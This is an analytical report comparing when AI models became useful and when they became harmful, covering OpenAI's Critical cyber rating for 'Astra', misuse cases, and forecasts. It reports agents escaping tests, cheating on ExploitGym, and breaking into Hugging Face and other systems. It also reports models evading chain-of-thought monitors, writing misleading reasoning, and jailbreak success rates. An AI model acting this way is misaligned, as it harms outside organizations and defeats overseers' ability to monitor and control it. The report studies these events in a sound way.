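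OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, for more capable future versions of Astra, until 28 August, 21 days after the flag. It lifted the hold four days before it confirmed the crossing and six days before anyone outside the company could use Astra under the limited release.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Staff were expected to pause the work if the monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

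### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws, is the most striking test result but among the weakest evidence, because Astra may have relied partly on memory. OpenAI describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from a later year and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. On another private test, with 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses to contain its own models, Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown, so memory can't explain the difference.

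The best evidence came from long attempts on widely used software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

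These results fit the part of OpenAI's threshold about working without human help. They fit the rest less well, because the threshold refers to many well-defended systems and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system. The security firm Irregular, which also tested Astra before release, found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was probably right to treat the model as Critical, especially given AISI's later results on Zero Energy. But the confirmation was a judgement its own experts made from a few impressive cases.

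### What OpenAI released and what it held back

OpenAI confirmed the crossing on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the flag. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's programme for security defenders would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". If that meant a week, ordinary customers would have got access about 34 days after the flag.

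The version on general sale lacked many of the capabilities that had earned the rating. At launch it was for defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, and OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions. OpenAI planned to widen that access through Daybreak Blue, one of two access levels for approved defenders it had introduced on 10 August. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for cybersecurity.

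Astra's results in the system card depended heavily on its level of access. When OpenAI asked it to write exploits that would prove a flaw was real, it completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks to test an organization's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

In September, Astra was almost useless for this work to a security firm with standard access, but a firm with Daybreak Blue could have delegated most of it to the same model. The date Astra became useful to security professionals therefore depended more on OpenAI's access rules than on what the model could do. If danger appears to have come before usefulness in this field, that is partly because OpenAI responded to the danger by withholding the useful function.

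OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A user of ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool could sometimes review the problem and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software would stop. This matters to firms that want to delegate a long task and come back to find it finished.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent tries would have about an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI expects other safeguards to catch many of these attempts, including filters that check output as the model produces it and reviews that can lead to account bans. Four outside companies tested the full set of safeguards and found no serious way around it. OpenAI's own automated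 searches found new tricks that drew out help with exploits, and the company added protections against them before launch.

One safeguard had become less dependable. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring was harder with Astra than with Sol and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48% for Sol. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during the 27 days, but AISI, which noted that it had limited time, did not finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent.

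OpenAI began selling the withheld abilities on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra, also rated Critical by OpenAI, that was trained to find flaws and confirm that they are exploitable while staying within limits set by the researcher using it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first, because of the damage it could do if misused.

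Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's results. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as serious. Mozilla began fixing them soon after OpenAI reported them.

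On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. Android Central reports 42.4% for Astra, so if OpenAI tested both in the same way, the new model was only modestly better. The larger change was that approved customers could now buy the model to write exploits, the same ability that made it dangerous. This came 90 days after OpenAI's first warning about Astra.

### No declared crossing in AI research

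No developer seems to have declared that a model has crossed a threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 and Astra below High for AI self-improvement, its name for this category. Anthropic judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the company's threshold, though with less confidence than before.

One of the tests behind Astra's rating uses 41 problems from OpenAI's research, most of them bugs that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI describes as a meaningful improvement on Sol but below its threshold for a High rating. Astra also did well at writing efficient code for OpenAI's chips and at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI cautions that the second task is far from running a full-scale training project.

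Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had met a goal it had set itself: to build an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn (2026) describes the evidence in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and the top tenth of spenders spent $7,000 or more.

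OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures effort, though Kahn describes it as research output, and agents can put a lot of effort into work that nobody uses. The spending is better evidence that researchers found agents useful, though they were spending their employer's money. Researchers still rarely delegated high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

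A model can meet the intern goal and still fall below OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. That threshold is roughly the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024, and an intern would help less than that. In AI research, then, people delegated work to models before any developer declared that a model had crossed its threshold, though this order follows partly from how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google define their thresholds.

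OpenAI also has a stake in this judgement, because declaring the threshold crossed would mean stronger controls on the agents its own researchers use every day. There is no sign that it adjusted Astra's score to avoid those controls, but outsiders can't run the test, which is built from OpenAI's private research.

### Which crossings the record could miss

Developers choose the tests as well as interpret the results, and the choice of tests could decide a close case. In biology, Astra was above the line on three of OpenAI's four High tests. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may have become too easy to distinguish between models. Without them, Astra would have been above the line on one test of two. Replacing tests that have become too easy is good practice, and OpenAI did not use the change to lower Astra's rating.

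The developer's rating also determines what it may sell. On 10 August, three days after it flagged Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a hacking specialist based on Sol. According to The Next Web, Astra had stalled because OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, whereas it had rated the specialist High. OpenAI applied its policy consistently, but a company under pressure to sell has a reason to find that a model falls just short of Critical. A dramatic warning can also be good publicity, as GPT-2's critics suspected, so a company can have a commercial reason to issue one.

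The record contains only the hazards that somebody looked for, found and announced. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, its highest danger level. Astra was the first model to get that rating, and it was not involved. The break-in shows that a model can get into another company's systems before its developer announces that the model has reached the highest level. It does not prove that OpenAI overlooked a model that had reached Critical, because that threshold requires success against hardened systems.

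Companies without a written policy can't report crossing a threshold. A missed crossing makes danger seem to arrive later than it did, while a precautionary flag can make it seem to arrive earlier. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. False alarms are probably more common in biology, where the decisive tests are slow, and missed crossings are probably more common in automated research, where companies hold nearly all the evidence.

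The gaps are also uncertain because the table uses the date a developer disclosed a hazard, which may be later than the date it recognized the hazard. If a developer recognizes a hazard in March and announces it with the release in June, the gap in the table is zero. Astra's gap is one of the few that approximately measures the time from recognizing a hazard to releasing the model. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the other developers acted faster.

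### Doubts about releasing the next models

The table does not include the companies' latest models because they are unreleased. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were far more capable than any on sale and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

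Mills's sources gave two main reasons. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get around safety rules if cheating brings a higher score. The most advanced models had hidden their reasoning, or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

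Most of the sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. But some senior staff have expressed similar concerns in public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn notes that Pachocki also gave a reason to continue, which was that defenders would need smarter models.

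If the companies did keep such models to themselves, outside customers would never get to judge whether they were useful. The models could still do valuable work inside the companies, and Mills mentions that the companies could sell products built on them, for example in science and mathematics, instead of offering general access. Outsiders would then see almost nothing of how useful the models were, and would miss much of the danger.

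An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. Neither company denied in its reply that the unreleased models are hard to control. Anthropic's point about internal models is well supported, since Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

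## Adoption, misuse and accidents in real use

A model's release date shows when customers could first buy it, but they may take months to trust it with whole tasks, or never do. Criminals also have to decide whether to trust it, and they rarely announce their decision. The evidence for when either group began to rely on a model comes from people's accounts of their own work, surveys, and reports of damage, many of which were written by the companies whose models were involved.

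### When programmers began to delegate

Many experienced programmers think coding agents became good enough for whole tasks around November 2025. On 4 January 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called that month an inflection point. Willison (2026) wrote that models had improved only a little, but that this had suddenly let them solve many harder problems. Martin Fowler, who has written several standard books on software design, agreed in May. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming. Tornhill has since produced plenty of software by directing agents.

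Willison and Fowler both credit the change to two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.2 until 11 December. OpenAI's November models were GPT-5.1, announced on the 12th, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for long programming jobs, which followed on the 19th. On a page that collects his posts about the change, Willison (2026) names GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2, which fits the release dates.

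The month is also uncertain. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that, with some exceptions, coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noticed the jump weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, he suspects that a small change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have made the difference. In *My personal tipping point*, the programmer levon003 (2026) chose the week of 12 to 16 January, when agents wrote most of the code. Fowler attributes some of this spread to the Christmas break, which gave busy people time to try the new models. Late November to mid-January is therefore a better estimate for this group than any single month.

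The main change in their work was that they handed over more of it at once. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, found the earlier tools useful but clumsy. After November, an agent could work for an hour and produce a whole website that was flawed but credible. Max Woolf, who had been a sceptic, began with small scripts that collected video data and ended up rebuilding parts of a major machine-learning library in another programming language. Levon003 spent half an hour adding a menu to a data tool, a job that would not have been worth doing by hand.

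Ford and the others kept delegating work to the model, which is better evidence of its usefulness than Ford's estimate that he would once have paid $25,000 for the work on his own website. The estimate is a poor measure of the model's value because he had left similar projects unfinished for a decade rather than pay anyone to complete them.

A modest improvement in the models can cause such an abrupt change in behaviour. The invented firm whose checks catch every error gains $100 from a success and spends $35 on each try, so it loses $5 on the average try at a success rate of 30% and gains $5 at 40%. If many programmers have similar costs, an improvement of this kind can persuade them all to start delegating within a few weeks. Their testimony is therefore better evidence of when models became useful than of how much the models had improved.

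Not everyone noticed much improvement. Lambert thought agents were far easier to use on new projects than in a company's existing code, where changes have to meet strict standards. METR's second trial of developers, which began in August 2025, found no statistically significant time saving, though METR thinks the true saving was larger. Woolf complained that nobody could describe the improvement in public without sounding like a promoter, so evidently many people he encountered still doubted it. Willison's collection consists of posts about the change, which programmers who noticed nothing had little reason to write.

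### Adoption in other work

Surveys support the view that delegation came late, but they also show that many programmers found AI useful well before November 2025. GitHub began selling Copilot, an assistant that completes code, in June 2022. In Stack Overflow's mid-2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but only about 31% used agents, and 38% had no plans to use them. Some of those agent users were presumably already delegating whole tasks, so delegation began before the November accounts, which show when it became common among enthusiasts.

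Businesses as a whole moved much more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and about 9% said yes in mid-2025. By the turn of the year the figure was between 17% and 18%, but in the meantime the bureau had changed its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. Most of the increase probably comes from the new wording rather than from any November effect. Even with the broader question, more than four-fifths of firms reported no use, and the survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as one that delegates its programming to AI.

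AI became useful in customer support much earlier. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages from late 2020. The assistant suggested replies, and workers with access resolved 15% more problems per hour. Newer workers gained most. The model was far weaker than those of 2025, but workers could read a suggestion in seconds and ignore it if it was bad.

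*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. However, about 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one. AI had apparently helped scientists generate hypotheses more than it helped them run experiments, which limited its usefulness.

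The reported saving of seven hours may be unreliable. It is about 17% of a 40-hour week, close to the 20% that the developers in METR's study believed they had saved when AI had slowed them down. Google, which sells AI to scientists, also helped run the survey. Daily use is harder to misjudge than time saved, and it suggests that by September 2026 many scientists had found at least some tasks for which they trusted a model.

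### Faked faces and voices

Synthetic media (images, video and sound generated by a model) caused harm well before it had much legitimate use. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in, and other users soon shared free software for making more. In 2019, when few businesses were buying face-swapping, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without the consent of the person shown.

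Fraud with cloned voices followed a similar course. In March 2019 a caller imitating the head of a German company persuaded the chief executive of its British subsidiary to transfer €220,000. The firm's insurer believed the caller had used AI to copy the voice, though that is less certain than the theft. ElevenLabs, now one of the best-known sellers of synthetic speech, opened its service to the public only in January 2023 and warned of misuse within days.

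Part of the reason is that a harmful fake doesn't have to be very good. A fraudster needs one person to believe a voice for a few minutes, and a sexual image can humiliate someone even if viewers know it is false. An advertiser needs every second of an ad to look right. Consent probably matters as much as quality, because a film studio has to get an actor's permission and an abuser acts without it.

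These cases are the best evidence that observed harm can appear before a market does. They are much weaker evidence about the danger thresholds in companies' policies. Those thresholds concern mass casualties or very large economic damage, and a harm can ruin a victim's life while falling far below them.

### Crime with a coding tool

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, the scheme targeted at least 17 organizations, including some in healthcare, emergency services and government, and some ransom demands reached six figures. In November Anthropic described an espionage campaign it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded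 with a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work.

Claude was not very reliable in the espionage campaign. It sometimes overstated its findings or produced login details that did not work. The case fits the argument that models become dangerous sooner at tasks where failures are easy to spot and do little harm to the user.

The first serious criminals to delegate work to a coding agent appear to have done so at around the same time as the first professional programmers, and before most professionals were willing to. Nearly a third of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey were using agents by mid-2025. The extortion report came about three months before Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that criminals could delegate before programmers could, because the comparison is between the most adventurous criminals and a broad group of programmers.

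The extortion report also came more than five months before February 2026, when OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity. People had therefore observed harm before OpenAI raised even a precautionary flag, and someone who watched only for flags would have missed that harm. However, the flag came from a different company and concerned much worse attacks.

### The threat reports of 2026

By September 2026, criminals were using models with much less human direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, Claude carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

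An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the same operation, the attackers collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations and ran a search for unknown software flaws that continued while its members were away.

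These cases are good evidence that models contributed materially, but they do not measure uplift, because Anthropic judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation and has no comparison group of criminals working without AI. The Russian group would have been formidable without AI, since Anthropic's attribution matches public reports linking it to an established espionage team. The uplift was probably larger for a lone French-speaking activist, who took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. Anthropic thinks campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

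The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable or Mythos models, and partly credits their safeguards. The attackers still did a great deal of damage without the developer's most dangerous models. When the best model crosses a threshold is therefore a poor guide to when ordinary people start being harmed.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system, so the model's useful work was also the harmful work. The system was built for the state intelligence service and covers about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant presumably judged the model good enough to do the job of a software team, which would count as delegated use in any other business. At his request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from one part of the system. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not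 shut down the system, which runs on local computers with a different model.

A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of programmers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, and members returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

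### Biology without a known attack

There is no publicly known biological attack in which an AI model gave material help. Anthropic's report describes five cases of biological work that could support weapons development, and the company believes it is the first private firm to disclose such cases. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

The amount of help varied. One researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of request, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. For another project, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus,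 though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a poxvirus.

These cases are stronger evidence of usefulness than of danger, because people rarely evade restrictions to use a tool that does not help them. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude, and they or their suppliers disguised their location to reach it. One platform served dozens of life scientists who were frustrated by Claude's refusals. Its developers treated this as a customer service problem and passed sensitive questions to a competitor's more permissive model.

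The absence of an attack is only mildly reassuring. Very few people try to make biological weapons, so even if a model greatly improved their chances, years might pass without an attack. Investigators might also never learn that an attacker had used a model. The record is evidence against a rapid wave of amateur attacks caused by chatbots, but it provides little evidence about whether the chance of a rare disaster has risen slightly.

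### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented harms from the most capable models are accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this back to 12 May, when an agent that was supposed to work alone during a training run left a note for others in an internal store of software packages. Other agents began using the store as a message board, and on 26 May one of them found a way through it to the internet. By 4 July their activity had crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were back online and had a new message board.

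The agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test on which OpenAI later scored GPT-6 Cyber. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for answers online and decided that Hugging Face might have them. From 10 July they used leaked login details and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's working servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

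The agents gained nothing from this. Most had already found the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. Better hacking skill made the accident possible, but the agents acted because of a mistaken idea about how to get a good mark on a test that may have had impossible questions.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with the crash in July did not know what these observations meant.

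A research model that OpenAI never intended to sell was mainly responsible for the break-in. But some of the harm came from a released model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) points out, copied some private test data into a public collection. The public could not buy either model in the form used in the test, because OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters that customers' requests pass through.

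### Accidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organizations. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open by mistake. A later search found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

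Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models in the first three cases used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the library's defences removed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

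Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, a developer that did 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in, while one that did 100,000 would have about a 99% chance. The runs were not independent, since four of the six were attempts at the same exercise. Still, behaviour too rare to appear in a careful trial can become almost certain at the scale at which companies test their models.

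Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, reasoning that Claude believed the real systems were part of a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames reckless pursuit of the task and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

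Accidents can begin before a model crosses any company's capability threshold. Guessing a weak password is far below those thresholds, but a model that guesses the password to a stranger's server is dangerous because of how it behaves and how poorly its testers have contained it. A better-behaved model may have fewer accidents even if it is better at hacking.

Other organizations soon reported accidents. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that one of its models had behaved similarly in testing. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times and found 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. The testers had given the agents internet access on purpose. None of the attacks succeeded.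 Mythos 5 carried out most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the rest, both in versions not on general sale, as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes.

In June an OpenAI model reached non-public files on a government statistics portal while researching the cost of Australian healthcare (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) adds that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the model saw personal records. Australia's prime minister also accuses the model of writing files to an internal server, which investigators have yet to confirm. The damage was slight, but the model was doing ordinary research that a customer might delegate, so the incident is more relevant to everyday use than a break-in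 by a model told to hack something in a test.

The public learned of most of these accidents long after they happened. The dates below come from the organizations and from Willison's (2026) list of such accidents.

| Accident | When it happened | When it became public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | after 31 August 2026 | more than seven months |
| Three other Claude incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 30 July 2026 | up to four months |
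| Google's Gemini, three companies | May 2026 | 18 September 2026 | four months |
| OpenAI model, Australian portal | June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | three months |
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | from 10 July 2026 | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | six to eleven days |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | one week |

The delay was shortest in the two cases that someone noticed at the time. Anthropic managed to contact two organizations about its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Google had known since July but said nothing until a newspaper asked, because Gemini had stopped each time it identified a system as a real company's and, in Google's view, had done no harm. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May.

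### How the dates compare

| Field | Signs of usefulness | Earliest known harm | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked faces and voices | few legitimate buyers before the 2020s | late 2017 (faces), March 2019 (voices) | harm first |
| Software and hacking: misuse | paid assistants from June 2022, common delegation from November 2025 to January 2026 | extortion reported in August 2025 | harm after assistants, before common delegation |
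| Software and hacking: accidents | as above | January 2026 | harm at about the time delegation became common |
| Biology | nearly half of scientists in all fields using AI daily by September 2026 | no known attack | use first so far |
| AI research | heavy delegation at OpenAI by August 2026 | none traced to faster research | use first so far |

In software, AI was useful enough for people to pay for assistants three years before it was used for serious crime, but people did not commonly delegate work to it until a few months after that crime. The comparison with delegation is more informative about coding agents, because the extortionist used an agent rather than a tool that completes lines of code.

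For biology and AI research, future events or the discovery of past misuse could still change the order. Victims and developers miss a lot of it. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do with a rival's model or one on their own computers. Criminals who use stolen access look like the paying customers they stole it from. The activist who took the political records used stolen access for a month. These gaps make the first harm seem to have happened later than it did.

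Enthusiasts' testimony makes AI models look useful earlier than they were. People who love a new tool try it early and write about it at once, while a bank that adopts it two years later may never write about it. If the record dates usefulness too early and harm too late, it is biased towards showing that usefulness came first. The cases where harm came first, such as faked sexual images, are therefore more convincing than the cases where no harm has yet appeared.

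Companies' interests are harder to allow for because they can bias reports in either direction. A developer may keep quiet about misuse that embarrasses it, as Google did about its accidents. It may also exaggerate how much its model contributed to a crime, since a model that can run an espionage campaign could impress customers. Reports that outsiders can check deserve more weight. Hugging Face published its own technical account of the July break-in, and Microsoft had independently described the attacks on hotel networks that Anthropic attributes to the Russian group. No outsider has confirmed Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign.

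## Forecasts of both kinds of threshold

Safeguards take time to prepare, so developers have to predict when their models will become dangerous. Firms that plan to use models also predict when the models will be good enough. Since late 2024, several groups of forecasters have made numerical forecasts for one or both of these thresholds, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### One survey on usefulness and danger

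The website AI Digest ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) set out the questions, and Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. Annualized revenue in the table is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Question | Relevant to | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome |
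|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | usefulness | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | usefulness | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | usefulness | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | danger | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| High rating from OpenAI for biological and related risks | danger | Medium | 30% likely | happened |
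| Medium rating from OpenAI for cybersecurity | danger | Low | 60% likely | happened |
| Medium rating from OpenAI for model autonomy | danger | Low | 65% likely | happened |

The forecasters were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest found most of them through X and its own newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Despite these expectations of rapid progress, the group predicted only about half the actual revenue, and its forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. It overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified.

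Some forecasters who explained their answers about Cybench, a hacking test, thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny. These forecasters were therefore predicting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do. Anthropic nevertheless ran 39 of the 40 tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of them.

Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. By this measure, revenue surprised them most, followed by hacking ability.

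Both of those questions came with outdated starting values. The one for revenue used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. For Cybench, Binksmith and colleagues did not know that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45%.

The errors are easier to compare in months. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, it passed $16 billion in early August 2025, about five months earlier than the median forecast implied. If the best Cybench score rose evenly from 45% to 82%, it passed 62% in mid-June, about six and a half months early. If forecasters had known the right starting values and expected the same growth, they would have predicted about $21.8 billion and 72%, and both errors would have shrunk to about three months. These figures are rough because scores actually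 rise in jumps, when new models come out. Still, they give little reason to think that commercial success was harder to foresee than hacking skill.

### A rating that may not have been a mistake

The two accounts of the survey differ on how OpenAI rated its o1-preview model when the survey began. Binksmith and colleagues list it as Low for biological and related risks and Medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. Epoch AI is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* describes OpenAI's original scorecard, which had biology at Medium and cybersecurity at Low. The survey also asked forecasters whether a model would reach Medium for cybersecurity, which would have been pointless if one already had. The 30% forecast for biology was therefore for a rise of one level, not two.

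It is less clear that the forecast was wrong. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the biology question as ambiguous. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. But Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* makes clear that OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 their biology ratings as a precaution, without confirming that either had crossed the threshold.

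A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The 30% forecast scores 0.49 if a precautionary flag counts as a crossing and 0.09 if the question requires a confirmed one.

The evidence does not fully support Epoch AI's conclusion that the forecasters underestimated how much models would help people without expertise. The rating reflects OpenAI's uncertainty, and the best laboratory trial of that year found no significant benefit for novices. The forecasters may have been roughly right about biology but wrong about how soon OpenAI would become unable to rule out the danger.

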